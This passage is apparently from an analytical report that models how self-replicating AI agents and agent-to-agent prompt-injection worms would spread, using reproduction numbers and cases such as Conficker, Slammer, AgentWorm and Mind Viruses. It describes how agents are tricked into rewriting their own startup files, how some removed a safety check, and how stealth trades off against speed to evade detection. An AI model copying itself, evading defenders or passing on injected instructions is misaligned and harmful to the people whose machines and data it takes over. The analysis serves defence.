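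A simpler remedy was to switch off an obsolete feature by changing one line in a configuration file. At most ten servers showed any sign that their administrators had done this, perhaps because most suppliers did not mention in their announcements that it would help.

Rescorla fitted a curve to the first wave, in which the share of servers still vulnerable after t days is 60% + 36% × e^(−0.11t). We can use this curve to estimate how much a faster attacker would gain. Slapper appeared 45 days after the fix, when the curve gives 60%. If it had appeared after one day, as Witty did, 92% of the servers would still have been vulnerable, and its R would have been about one and a half times as high.

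Guan and colleagues warn that an AI worm could exploit new flaws within days of their publication, faster than most organisations can patch. On Rescorla's figures, that speed would matter less than the large share of servers that nobody patched at all. But his data are from 2002, when administrators installed most fixes by hand. An attacker gains more from speed when more hosts are patched quickly. For example, if automatic updates fix 95% of hosts within two weeks, a worm that arrives on the first day finds about 20 times as many susceptible hosts as one that arrives after a month.

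### Infections that last for years

Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, shortly after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. Two months later, a third of computers still lacked the patch. Security companies and researchers soon took over nearly all of the web addresses through which the worm's creators sent it instructions, and the creators later abandoned it. Infected computers kept contacting those addresses, so researchers could track the worm's removal for an unusually long time.

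*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed almost six years of this record in 62 countries. Nearly a million computers still had the worm at the end. In the median country, the number of infections fell by 0.9% a week, or 37% a year. In many countries, infections fell more slowly than the share of computers running the vulnerable versions of Windows. People with infected computers were apparently less likely than others to replace them.

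This rate of decline does not by itself give D. In the equation for dI/dt, infections decline at the rate (1 − R)/D, so the same decline can result from slow cleaning or from faster cleaning followed by reinfection. If Conficker had stopped spreading, a decline of 0.9% a week would mean that the average infection lasted 111 weeks, a little over two years. If R was 0.9, the average infection lasted 11 weeks.

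The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, reported that some organisations had cleaned their computers but were reinfected with Conficker after a restart. It built a "vaccination" tool to keep the worm out. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored repeated warnings and that others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

Conficker also made itself hard to remove. It switched off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs and blocked access to security websites. An AI agent with control of a computer could do the same and adapt its methods to the security software it found.

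Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in those countries. This is weak evidence that the centres don't work, because few countries had one, and staff at the German centre said much of Germany's response to Conficker came before the centre opened. Richer countries with less unlicensed software had far fewer infections at the peak. Asghari and colleagues concluded that automatic updates and automatic cleaning are among the strongest tools, and that suppliers should provide them even to people with unlicensed copies.

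### Kill switches

WannaCry began to spread in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited. Each new copy tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it received an answer. A security researcher registered the address, which halted the attack after seven hours. This left every computer as vulnerable as before, but it reduced q because most new copies shut down as soon as they started. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

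Defenders cannot rely on an AI agent having a switch like this, and an agent that has one may remove it, as some of the Toronto agents removed a faulty safety check.

Mozi, a worm that infects routers, video recorders and similar devices, survived a kill switch. In late 2023 someone, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent infected devices an update that removed the worm, and many people considered it finished. In 2025, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found about 12,500 infected devices a day, roughly as many as other researchers had counted in 2019 and 2022 (*MoZombie*).

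The newest flaw that Mozi exploits became public in 2022, and the worm has apparently had no recent updates. Its infections last a median of about 10 hours and a mean of about two days. Because the infected population is stable despite these short infections, Mozi must infect several thousand devices every day, either for the first time or again after someone has restarted or cleaned them. The supply of vulnerable devices can also grow. At one Pakistani internet provider, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014, starting around 3 September 2025, and Mohammed and colleagues suspect that someone had connected a batch of old devices.

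The following table shows what R would be if replicas in the worked example lasted as long as these worms' infections. With the example's other values unchanged, R is 0.02 times the number of days a replica lasts.

| Source of D | Average infection | R of the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red, from the two-factor model | 9 hours | 0.008 |
| Mozi in 2025 | 2 days | 0.04 |
| Conficker, if its late R was 0.9 | 11 weeks | 1.6 |
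| Conficker, if it no longer spread | 111 weeks | 16 |

Mozi can survive with short infections because it scans quickly and automatically. An agent that makes five attempts a day would need infections that last at least 50 days. Some computers infected with Conficker went uncleaned for that long, but Conficker used few resources once installed. A replica that fills a computer's memory or occupies an expensive GPU is more likely to be noticed.

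### Hosts with several weaknesses

The worms above carried fixed sets of attacks, so an owner who closed the right holes was safe from them. An adaptive agent can look for any weakness. Suppose every host has three weaknesses, and its owner fixes each one in time with probability 0.8. A worm that can exploit only one of them finds 20% of hosts open. An adaptive agent needs only one of the three to remain, and if owners fix them independently of one another, the share of hosts that it finds open is

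1 − 0.8³ = 49%

This raises s, and so R, by a factor of 2.4. A worm with an R of 0.5 would then have an R of 1.2 and could cause an outbreak. With ten weaknesses per host, the share is 89%. To keep the share at 20%, owners would have to fix each of three weaknesses with probability 0.93, or each of ten with probability 0.98.

The independence assumption is the most likely to fail, because an owner who fixes one flaw probably fixes others too. In the extreme case, where 80% of owners fix everything and 20% fix nothing, the adaptive agent finds 20% of hosts open, the same share as the simple worm.

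Rescorla's data give an idea of how strong the real correlation might be. Among servers that did not share an operator with others in the sample, those with an up-to-date version of the Apache web server had about 2.4 times the odds of getting the OpenSSL fix. A population with this degree of correlation might consist of two equal groups, one that fixes each weakness with probability 0.96 and one that does so with probability 0.64, which keeps the average at 0.8. An owner who has fixed one weakness then has an 83% chance of having fixed another given weakness, compared with 67% for an owner who hasn't. In this population, the adaptive agent finds 43% of hosts open, so correlation of this strength removes only a small part of its advantage.

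The correlation may be much stronger among home computers. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's infected addresses with those of GameoverZeus, a newer malware. About 15% of GameoverZeus addresses also had Conficker, although the median country had only one Conficker infection per thousand broadband subscribers at the worm's peak. Shared and changing addresses distort the comparison, but the overlap was still 6% when the researchers matched addresses day by day.

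Neglect also affects D. An adaptive agent can enter additional hosts whose owners have fixed some weaknesses, and those owners probably notice intruders sooner. Suppose the 20% of hosts open to the simple worm are all neglected and stay infected for 60 days, while another 23%, open only to the adaptive agent, stay infected for 10 days. The agent can enter more than twice as many hosts, but its R is only 19% higher because the extra hosts stay infected for much less time.

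### Whether patching can stop an adaptive worm

Guan and colleagues write that patching has so far been enough to interrupt the spread of worms, because each worm used a fixed set of flaws. They argue that an adaptive worm can try a different attack when an owner patches one flaw. Their own worm supports this, since it devised attacks for many kinds of hosts and exploited flaws that became public after its model was trained.

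The contrast with older worms is less sharp than suggested, because patching protected individual computers from particular attacks but rarely reached enough of them to end an outbreak. Conficker and Mozi both survived for years after patches were released for the flaws they exploited. In December 2008, Conficker's creators also made it spread through infected USB drives and network folders with weak passwords, so even a computer with the Windows patch could catch it.

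Guan and colleagues also propose defences that do not depend on knowing which flaw a worm will use, such as dividing a network into segments to reduce the number of hosts a replica can reach. Suppose each infected host causes 0.05 infections outside its segment, and the agent takes over every segment it enters. With 33 hosts per segment, each infected segment infects 1.65 others on average, and the agent keeps spreading. With 11 hosts per segment, the average falls to 0.55 and the outbreak fades, provided that hosts in smaller segments cause no more outside infections than hosts in larger ones.

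Good password practice protects against worms that log in with guessed or stolen passwords, which software patches don't prevent. Conficker exploited weak passwords, and the Toronto worm could enter some hosts only with a password from another machine. Expiring passwords quickly also makes it harder for an agent to return to a cleaned host.

Detection can shorten D however the agent got in, but only if someone responds to the alarm. The evidence on whether people respond is discouraging. Rescorla's tests were harmless but looked to an intrusion detection system like attempts to exploit the OpenSSL flaw. He ran them on 893 servers twice a day for weeks, and only two administrators complained. Others may have noticed and said nothing, and monitoring has improved since 2002.

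AI could help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers use them, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to do this. But in the cases above, a fix usually existed well before the outbreak, and the delay was in installing it. An AI that writes patches faster would not have changed much for Code Red, Slapper or WannaCry. An AI that also tests and installs patches could lower s considerably, but only on computers whose owners allow it.

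The effects of these defences multiply because R is a product. Cutting s, q and D by a quarter each reduces R by 58%, which almost cancels the 2.4-fold gain from having three independent weaknesses to choose from. Good management can have a larger effect. Four weeks after the OpenSSL announcement, 71% of servers run by the smallest operators were still vulnerable, compared with 15% at Verio, a large hosting company, so patching alone made a nearly fivefold difference in s.

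An organisation that manages its computers this well has a reasonable chance of keeping an adaptive agent below the threshold inside its own network. The claim that patching will fail is much more convincing for the kinds of devices Mozi infects, which often have no one to install a patch, change a password or respond to an alarm. The internet provider may be the only party able to act on these devices. During Code Red, some providers temporarily blocked web traffic to and from their customers and quickly notified those whose computers were spreading the worm.

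## Generation time and the race with the response

R is the number of successors a replica produces over its lifetime, whether that is an hour or a year. It shows whether an outbreak can sustain itself, but not how fast the outbreak grows or how long defenders have to act.

### Growth rate and doubling time

In the simple model with removal, the number of infected hosts changes at the rate (R − 1) × I/D. The growth rate is therefore

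r = (R − 1)/D

and the doubling time is 0.69/r, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

The agent in the worked example has an R of 1.2 and a D of 60 days, so its population grows by a third of a percent a day and doubles in about 208 days. With the same R but a D of one day, an agent's population doubles in about 3.5 days. That agent has to make 300 attempts a day instead of five to get the same number of successes in one day. Either outbreak stops growing if defenders prevent 17% of new infections, but they have far less time to do so against the second agent.

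The growth rate alone doesn't show how hard an outbreak is to stop. An outbreak that grows by 10% a day could have an R of 1.2 and infections that last two days, or an R of 11 and infections that last 100 days. Defenders would have to prevent 17% of new infections in the first case and 91% in the second. To tell the two apart, they need to know how long infections last.

Below the threshold, the same formula gives the rate of decline, which can be very low. With an R of 0.6 and a D of 30 days, a population of 10,000 replicas would take almost a year to fall to 100.

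The simple model assumes that a new host can infect others immediately. The generation time, which is the average time between a replica's start and the start of the replicas it makes, then equals D. If copying and setup take a fixed time L, the generation time becomes D + L, and r is the solution of

R × e^(−rL) = 1 + r × D

For example, an agent with an R of 2 and a D of one day doubles its population in 17 hours if setup is instant and in 44 hours if setup takes a day. R is 2 in both cases as long as nobody removes the host during setup.

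### Slammer

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Microsoft had released a patch months earlier. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within 10 minutes and at least 75,000 hosts in all. The worm carried no harmful payload, but its traffic led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

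At first, the number of infected hosts doubled about every 8.5 seconds, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red. (The 8.5 seconds is really the average time between one host's successive infections. Under continuous growth, the outbreak would double in about six seconds.)

Slammer was fast because it was small. Code Red spent most of its time waiting, because it had to open a connection to each address and get a reply before it could send itself. Slammer fitted into one packet of 404 bytes, and the flaw it exploited required no reply, so each packet both searched for a host and tried to infect it. A computer with a connection of 100 megabits a second could in principle send more than 30,000 packets a second, and the average infected computer sent about 4,000 a second early in the outbreak. At the same bandwidth, a worm the size of Code Red (4 kilobytes) could have made only a tenth as many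 attempts.

Bandwidth soon limited Slammer as well. If 75,000 hosts had each kept sending 4,000 packets a second, the total would have been 300 million a second. The worm's full rate, which it reached after about three minutes, was just over 55 million because the copies were competing for the same connections.

### Moving gigabytes

An AI agent that carries its model has to send far more data than Slammer did. However, it sends that data only after breaking into a machine, whereas Slammer sent all of its code to every address it tried. Some agents could avoid sending a model. *Personality self-replicators* considers agents that run on a harness called OpenClaw and copy only the text files that define their personality, about 50 kilobytes in total. The table shows how long each kind of payload takes to send at full speed.

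| What is copied | Size | At 20 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 404 bytes | 0.2 milliseconds | 0.003 milliseconds |
| An agent's personality files | 50 kilobytes | 0.02 seconds | 0.4 milliseconds |
| A model with 9 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each | 4.5 gigabytes | 30 minutes | 36 seconds |
| A larger model | 20 gigabytes | 2.2 hours | 2.7 minutes |
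| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 gigabytes | 13 hours | 16 minutes |

The agent also needs time to break in and set up the model. Air and colleagues report that a replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and the three steps of their four-machine chain averaged 54 minutes. Those machines were in data centres. On a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, sending a 20-gigabyte model would take a little over two hours, so a replication might take three hours if we allow 50 minutes for the break-in and setup. The parent could send at most ten copies a day. If each new host downloaded the weights from a public repository instead, the parent's connection would no longer limit the rate of copying.

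The few hours it takes to transfer each copy matter only if targets are plentiful. The agent in the worked example produces a fertile replica only once every 50 days, so cutting the transfer from hours to seconds would hardly change its growth. Even where every host is susceptible, reasoning and failed attempts can take longer than the transfer. The Toronto worm averaged about five generations in seven days, or more than a day per generation, although most of its replicas did not have to install a model.

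### Palisade's simulator

Palisade Research built a public simulator to show how fast agents would spread if they were as effective outside the laboratory as in its trials. According to Palisade, each simulated model has the replication time and success rate measured in those trials, copies make further copies, and targets never run out. In the simulation, Opus produced 13,000 replicas within twelve hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the researchers call this an upper limit rather than a realistic baseline.

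The success rate accounts for failed attempts. Suppose every replica makes one 45-minute attempt after another, and 81% of attempts succeed, the rate for Opus 4.6. The population then grows by a factor of 1.81 each round and reaches about 13,000 after 16 rounds, or twelve hours. This calculation reproduces Palisade's figure while assuming that no replicas are removed, and Palisade does not list removal among its inputs.

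The assumption about targets fails quickly. Another twelve hours at the same rate would bring the total to about 170 million replicas. The rough estimate for exposed model servers left room for only 875 replicas. The simulated outbreak would pass that number in about nine hours.

The choice of success rate matters even sooner. In the laboratory, Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B, which had a success rate of 19%. If one Opus agent kept making Qwen copies at Opus's rate and those copies spread at Qwen's rate, there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours instead of 13,000.

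Searching for susceptible targets slows the spread further. If only one target in fifty were susceptible and every attempt took 45 minutes, even an agent with the 81% success rate would become only 1.3 agents on average after twelve hours, counting the original. To keep R at 1, defenders would have to remove replicas within about 46 hours on average, compared with about 56 minutes if susceptible targets were unlimited.

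### Anthropic's estimate for small devices

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap devices to have a doubling time of days. This is a projection, since they acknowledge that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton).

At a doubling time of three days, the projection requires each replica to make a fertile replica every 4.3 days, even if none are removed. A replica spread over 15 TV boxes, as in Anthropic's demonstration, would have to capture 3.5 boxes a day. At 0.39 tokens a second, it could use fewer than 10,000 tokens per captured box, including failed attempts and setup. That seems like very few for an agent that has to reason its way into unfamiliar devices. A model that fitted on one device would need to capture only one device every 4.3 days, so the projection is more plausible for a small, capable model than for one running on the demonstration's hardware.

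The projection also depends on how many devices are open to attack. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who objected that the researchers had "deliberately left unauthenticated" the access to their target machines. His objection applies to how fast the agent could spread as well as whether it could spread at all. If only one device in ten were open in this way, and the agent spent as long on each of the other nine, the doubling time would rise from three days to a month.

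Finally, replicas must last long enough for the population to grow. If a population would double every three days without removal, it doubles every 5.3 days when replicas last ten days on average, and every 22 days when they last five. If they last less than 4.3 days, it shrinks. The average Mozi infection in 2025 lasted about two days. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects such an agent to be hard to eradicate once it is loose. There would be no central point to shut down, so owners and internet providers would have to remove replicas device by device. That makes a long D likely, but many owners restart or unplug cheap devices without knowing that they are infected, which can shorten D.

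### How quickly and how widely defenders must act

An outbreak grows from one host to about 1,000 in ten doublings, if it survives its early generations. The table shows how long this takes at several doubling times.

| Outbreak | Doubling time | Time from one host to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 6 hours |
| Opus in Palisade's simulator | 53 minutes | 9 hours |
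| A replicator on cheap devices | 3 days (assumed) | 30 days |
| The worked example with a D of 60 days | 208 days | 5.7 years |

Within an hour, people at many sites were blocking the port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that Slammer used. Conditions were ideal, because the worm's packets were easy to recognise and few critical services used that port. But Slammer had infected almost every susceptible host long before the first filters were in place, so they reduced its traffic without limiting its spread. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automated defences could contain a worm this fast.

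The share of attempts that defenders must block depends on R rather than on speed. If filters block a fraction f of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, R falls to R × (1 − f). Code Red had an R of about 16 in the two-factor model, so filters that blocked 90% of its attempts would have left an R of 1.6, still above the threshold of 1. But the doubling time would have risen from 37 minutes to about 15 hours, giving people time to patch. An agent with an R of 1.2 falls below the threshold if filters block just over a sixth of its otherwise successful attempts, whether its replicas last a day or two months.

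Automated filters have to recognise what they block. Slammer sent the same packet everywhere, but an agent that devises a new attack for each target leaves no such pattern. A limit on how many machines a computer may contact could work against either, but not if the agent makes only five attempts a day, which is far below any practical limit.

### Slow and quiet spread

Air and colleagues argue that replicas could multiply faster than people can respond, since a replication takes under an hour and companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. The argument is strong if susceptible targets are plentiful. It looks weaker if the agent doubles every three days, because defenders need to notice only one of the replicas to get a first warning.

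Even when each replica is very hard to notice, somebody soon finds one in a growing population. Suppose each replica has the same chance of being noticed every day, and the median time until a given replica is noticed is 10 days. If the population starts from one replica and doubles every three days, there is an even chance that someone will have noticed at least one after about five days, when there are about three. Household devices have no security team, so suppose the median there is 1,000 days. The first detection then typically comes after about 24 days, when there are roughly 230 replicas.

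Someone who finds one replica may not recognise an outbreak. The owner of a slow TV box may just restart it, and a company may treat its own infection as an isolated break-in. Someone has to examine a copy, work out that it spreads, and find the others. Owners then have to act, and after earlier worms many took weeks to install a patch or never did.

The methods that detected earlier worms also work poorly against a slow agent. The research network that recorded Code Red covered 1/256 of all internet addresses. A single computer infected with Slammer, sending 4,000 packets a second, would have hit such a network about 16 times a second. An agent that tried five random addresses a day would hit it about once every 51 days, and one that chose real targets would never hit it.

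A fast worm can also be hard to detect. Moore and colleagues estimate that if Slammer had stopped scanning after 10 minutes, people would probably have taken hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines. People noticed Slammer because it kept flooding networks after it had run out of new hosts.

AI replicas produce signals that Slammer did not. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use, newly started model servers and network scanning. These signals are easier to see on an expensive server than on a TV box. They also don't depend on how fast the agent spreads, since a model that fills a device's memory does so even when the agent isn't attacking anything.

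An agent could make fewer attempts in order to avoid attention, but this would slow its growth. In the worked example with a D of 60 days, an agent that made one attempt a day instead of five would see its R fall from 1.2 to 0.24. To bring R back to 1.2, its replicas would have to last 300 days on average, and the population would then take almost three years to double. Over that time, owners would replace many of the infected machines for ordinary reasons. Stealth therefore helps an agent to spread only if it lengthens D by a larger factor than it reduces the number of attempts per day.

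## Instructions that spread from agent to agent

An instruction can spread between agents as fast as they read one another's messages, while an agent that carries its own weights may take an hour or more to reach each new machine. Someone plants the instruction in an email, a web page or a forum post that an agent will read. The agent treats it as part of its task, carries it out, and repeats it where other agents will read it. Security researchers call such planted text a prompt injection.

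The hosts here are agents that are already running, and the formula R = c × s × q × D still applies. An infected agent's output reaches c other agents a day, and a share s of them have the tools and permissions to pass the instruction on. Each agent in that share passes it on with probability q, and D is the number of days the instruction stays in an infected agent's memory or files.

### Morris II and its successors

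In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated the first such worm, which they named Morris II after the worm of 1988. It targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve relevant ones when drafting a reply. The attacker's email caused the model to copy the email's text into its reply, which was then stored by the recipient's assistant. *AgentWorm* points out that an assistant infected in this way stops spreading the text once it no longer retrieves the email, which keeps D short.

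In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, an automated system it uses to attack its own models, had found similar injections. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026) describes the simplest, an email that asked the assistant to reply in Spanish and quote the whole email at the end. The assistant did both, so its reply carried the instruction to the next reader. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). The company now trains future models to resist such injections, which should lower q.

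### What AgentWorm measured

*AgentWorm* tested OpenClaw, an open-source program with over 40,000 active installations that lets people run a personal agent on their own computers. At the start of every session, OpenClaw loads text files that describe the agent's personality and duties. The worm gets an agent to write the worm's text into one of these files. The agent then treats the text as its owner's wishes and repeats it in the channels it shares with other agents. The text survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested persistence, whereas a single restart removed Code Red.

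The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models. The worm spread through a link to a web page, an add-on (a "skill") from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or a direct message. A trial succeeded if the victim saved the worm's text, carried out a harmful command after a restart, and repeated the worm in a new conversation. The success rate was 63% overall and ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Of the three routes, skills had the highest success rate, at 82%.

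This success rate underestimates q in one respect, because an agent that refuses the harmful command can still pass the worm on. Kimi-K2.5 carried out the command in 48% of trials but repeated the worm in 55%. The rate overestimates q in another respect, because each trial allowed up to three attempts of up to eight conversational turns each. The first attempt succeeded only 22% to 62% of the time, depending on the model, and an agent that briefly reads a post in a busy channel gives the worm much less opportunity.

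The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. The average chain reached 4.8 hops with skills, 4.1 with web links and 3.0 with direct messages. Skills and links point to a fixed file, so the text stays the same as agents pass it on. In direct messages, each agent rewrote the text, and it gradually sounded less authoritative. A "Coordinator directive", for example, became a "Peer suggestion". These chains appear to have used Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model and the easiest to infect, so chains through a mixture of models would probably be shorter.

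### Where the reproduction numbers of 21 to 32 come from

The researchers used these success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents. They chose the SIS model, in which a cleaned agent can catch the worm again. Suppose an infected agent meets k others in each "interaction cycle", a fraction a of those meetings succeed, and operators clean a fraction γ of infected agents per cycle. The study's formula is then

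R = ln(1 + k × a) / (−ln(1 − γ))

Without cleaning, one infected agent becomes 1 + k × a infected agents by the end of a cycle. The logarithms convert this growth and the cleaning into continuous rates. With k = 5 and γ = 0.05, R is 21 for Kimi-K2.5 and 32 for Minimax-M2.5.

Setting R to 1 gives the share of infected agents that operators must clean in each cycle to stop the spread:

γ = k × a / (1 + k × a)

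With Kimi-K2.5, each infected agent infects two others per cycle (k × a = 2), so operators have to clean two of every three infected agents, or 67%, each cycle to keep the number from growing. The required share for Minimax-M2.5 is 81%.

The researchers measured a but assumed k and γ. They call five contacts "conservative" and say 5% approximates occasional manual oversight, but they give no data for either. The table shows how their estimates change if agents meet less often.

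| Contacts per cycle (k) | R if operators clean 5% per cycle | Share to clean per cycle for R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 to 32 | 67% to 81% |
| 1 | 6.6 to 12 | 29% to 46% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 to 1.6 | 4% to 8% |

The choice of model changes R by at most a factor of about two, while the assumed number of contacts changes it by a factor of 20 or more. At one contact every ten cycles, the worm would die out among agents using Kimi-K2.5 but could spread among those using Minimax-M2.5.

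*AgentWorm* concludes that cleaning alone cannot prevent a large outbreak, even if operators clean half of all infected agents per cycle. That is true at the five contacts per cycle the paper assumes, but at one contact per cycle, cleaning half would stop the worm for every model tested. The paper also doesn't specify how long a cycle is, so this rate could mean cleaning half of the infected agents every hour or every month.

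An R of 21 or more also requires an infected agent to keep meeting new agents. When operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, an infection lasts about 20 cycles, in which the agent would have 100 contacts. If these are always with the same five agents, it can infect only those five, though it may reinfect some after their operators clean them. An agent might meet new ones on a public forum, but many personal agents may rarely meet another agent at all.

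### Text that changes as it spreads

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured q over longer chains. They paired an infected agent with a clean one, let them exchange messages for ten turns each, and then wiped the conversation, so the instruction could survive only in the agents' files. To find instructions that spread, they had a language model rewrite candidates over many rounds and kept the most successful.

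Several of the resulting texts spread at a nearly constant rate from hop to hop. Agents that had saved the text in the file loaded at startup infected their partners in 55% of meetings. Agents that had saved it elsewhere often overlooked it later, and their rate was 17%. To infect one other agent on average before its own copy was removed, an infected agent would need about two meetings in the first case and six in the second.

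Some texts kept spreading while their content changed. One began as an argument for AI supremacy over humans, but after many hops the agents were mostly telling one another to maintain a protocol and wait for human direction. So a text can have an R above 1 while its harmful part has an R below 1. The texts whose content changed least included an instruction to copy them word for word.

Susceptibility varied widely between models and situations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the harmful instructions even when the researchers put them directly in its startup file, whereas GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with work to do often focused on it and failed to pass the text on. Agents that believed they were on a social network were more suspicious of messages. The researchers also built an imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where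 their method produced no text that spread through posts alone. They had moderate success only with a hybrid, in which a post persuaded agents to run a script that overwrote their startup files.

### Live platforms in 2026

The real Moltbook attracted tens of thousands of agents in early 2026, along with many attempts to manipulate them. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes posts that tried to make agents transfer cryptocurrency. Zenity did not verify whether any succeeded, and some agents recognised the attack and warned others in the comments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites research that traced most of the observed injection activity to a single actor. One person with a script can produce a large number of malicious posts, so a high count is poor evidence of self-sustaining spread.

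Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for such spread in 1.4 million Moltbook posts made up to 18 March 2026. After excluding a spam campaign that accounted for half of the posts, they used keywords and a language model to find about 2,000 posts designed to propagate themselves, then searched for copies. In the clearest case, a post contained instructions for agents to write in a particular forum, append the full invitation to everything they posted, and save this rule in their memory. Some agents posted as instructed, but seven accounts that posted on a synchronised schedule wrote most of the messages, and everyone else stopped soon after those seven did. The researchers found no sign that the recruited agents had recruited others.

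A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closer to spreading from agent to agent. Activity continued for a while after its main promoter slowed down, but fewer than ten of the posts with its installation command came from other agents, and some of its followers may have joined because their human owners found it amusing. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that probably no instruction spread successfully from agent to agent on Moltbook. Their search could have missed an instruction with unusual wording, and it did not cover private channels. Still, an outbreak with an R near 20 would have been hard to overlook on a public forum.

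*Red-teaming a network of agents* (Microsoft Research, 2026) describes a worm that circulated on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents acted on behalf of individual people. The researchers sent one agent a message with instructions to disclose its owner's private data and forward the message to one other agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, returned to the first, and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents used up their allowance of actions.

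This shows a very high q, since no agent in the chain refused. But each agent was told to forward the message to just one other, so R could not exceed 1 unless an agent disobeyed or forwarded it repeatedly. Instructions to forward it to three agents might have caused an outbreak or exhausted the allowances sooner. This is the only one of the live-platform cases with a documented chain of several hops, and researchers started it deliberately.

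### What a platform's operator can do

The operator of an agent platform may control every agent and message on it, whereas no one can patch or restart every computer on the internet. The allowances that stopped Microsoft's worm work like the scan limit of Sellke and colleagues, and they apply no matter how persuasive the text is.

An operator can also filter messages centrally. Under *AgentWorm*'s assumptions of five contacts and 5% cleaning per cycle, a filter would have to block 97% to 99% of otherwise successful transmissions to stop the spread. That is feasible if every copy is the same. The texts that spread most reliably either tell agents to copy them exactly, which makes them easy to match, or point to a single web page or skill, which someone can take down. A text that each agent rewrites is harder to filter, but it tends to weaken as it spreads.

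Resetting agents works best if the operator does it everywhere at once. Suppose 10,000 agents are infected and the number triples every cycle, as projected for Kimi-K2.5 without cleaning. If a reset misses 1% of them, 100 remain infected, and four cycles later about 8,000 are. The operator therefore also needs to make the agents resistant, as owners of ordinary computers do when they patch after cleaning.

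A warning may be enough to stop harmful texts from spreading between agents. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph about self-spreading instructions to the startup file, the spread stopped. They then tried over 150 new texts designed to get Claude Haiku 4.5 to ignore the warning, and none got past the first hop. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the text.

*AgentWorm* found written warnings much less effective than *Mind Viruses* did. The strongest one reduced the attack's average success rate across four models from 65% to 37%. It told agents not to change their own files at the request of outsiders, whereas the warning in *Mind Viruses* told them to refuse any request that they were also asked to pass on. The models and attacks differed too, so it is unclear whether the *Mind Viruses* warning would have stopped AgentWorm. Running each agent's tools in a sandbox,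 an isolated environment that discards changes when the session ends, stopped the worm completely. Agents blocked from running dangerous commands could no longer do the harm, but they still repeated the worm in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the restriction.

OpenClaw includes a sandbox, but the researchers found it switched off in all 50 user configurations they collected from GitHub. No one can switch it on for everyone, because OpenClaw runs on its owners' computers and connects to more than 50 messaging services. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads between different agent programs, so no single program's developers could reach every infected agent.

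The companies that supply the models may have more control. In February 2026, Creative Collaboration's *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next* described Anthropic and OpenAI as holding a "kill switch", because most OpenClaw agents relied on models running on those companies' servers. The two companies could refuse requests that contain a known worm, or suspend the accounts that send them. That control weakens as agent owners switch to other suppliers. Four of the five models in the AgentWorm study were among the ten most used with OpenClaw on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, and none of those four came from Anthropic or OpenAI.

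## Replication on rented computers

An agent that rents its machines needs no vulnerable hosts. Its spread depends on whether its copies earn more than they cost, and on how long their accounts stay open.

### METR's rogue replication threat model

METR defines rogue replication as an AI system's ability to obtain the resources it needs to run without humans, keep them, and avoid shutdown. Even when an AI can replicate reliably, shutting down servers still lowers R and can bring it below 1. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's 2024 work, therefore goes too far in saying that shutdowns become ineffective at that point.

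In November 2025, METR judged rogue replication very unlikely within six months. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours and 42 minutes. In METR's most aggressive projection, that task length would reach about 13 hours by April 2026, but METR considered even 20 hours too short for rogue replication. Agents would have to keep their resources while fraud teams and the police looked for them. Earlier agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

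METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that they could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR expected this to change substantially within months. An agent that rents computers has to keep paying for them, but a rogue deployment inside an AI company uses the company's own computers, so it can continue without earning anything until someone notices it.

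### An economic reproduction number

Suppose a copy spends all its profit on launching further copies. The number it launches before the provider closes its account is

R = (daily earnings − daily running costs) × D / launch cost

As before, D is the average number of days a copy stays active. The launch cost is the total cost of getting one more fertile copy running, including failed attempts.

A copy that earns $30 a day, costs $24 a day to run and lasts 20 days makes a profit of $120. If launching another copy costs $60, the first copy launches two others, so R is 2.0. If the first copy earns only $27 a day, R is 1.0.

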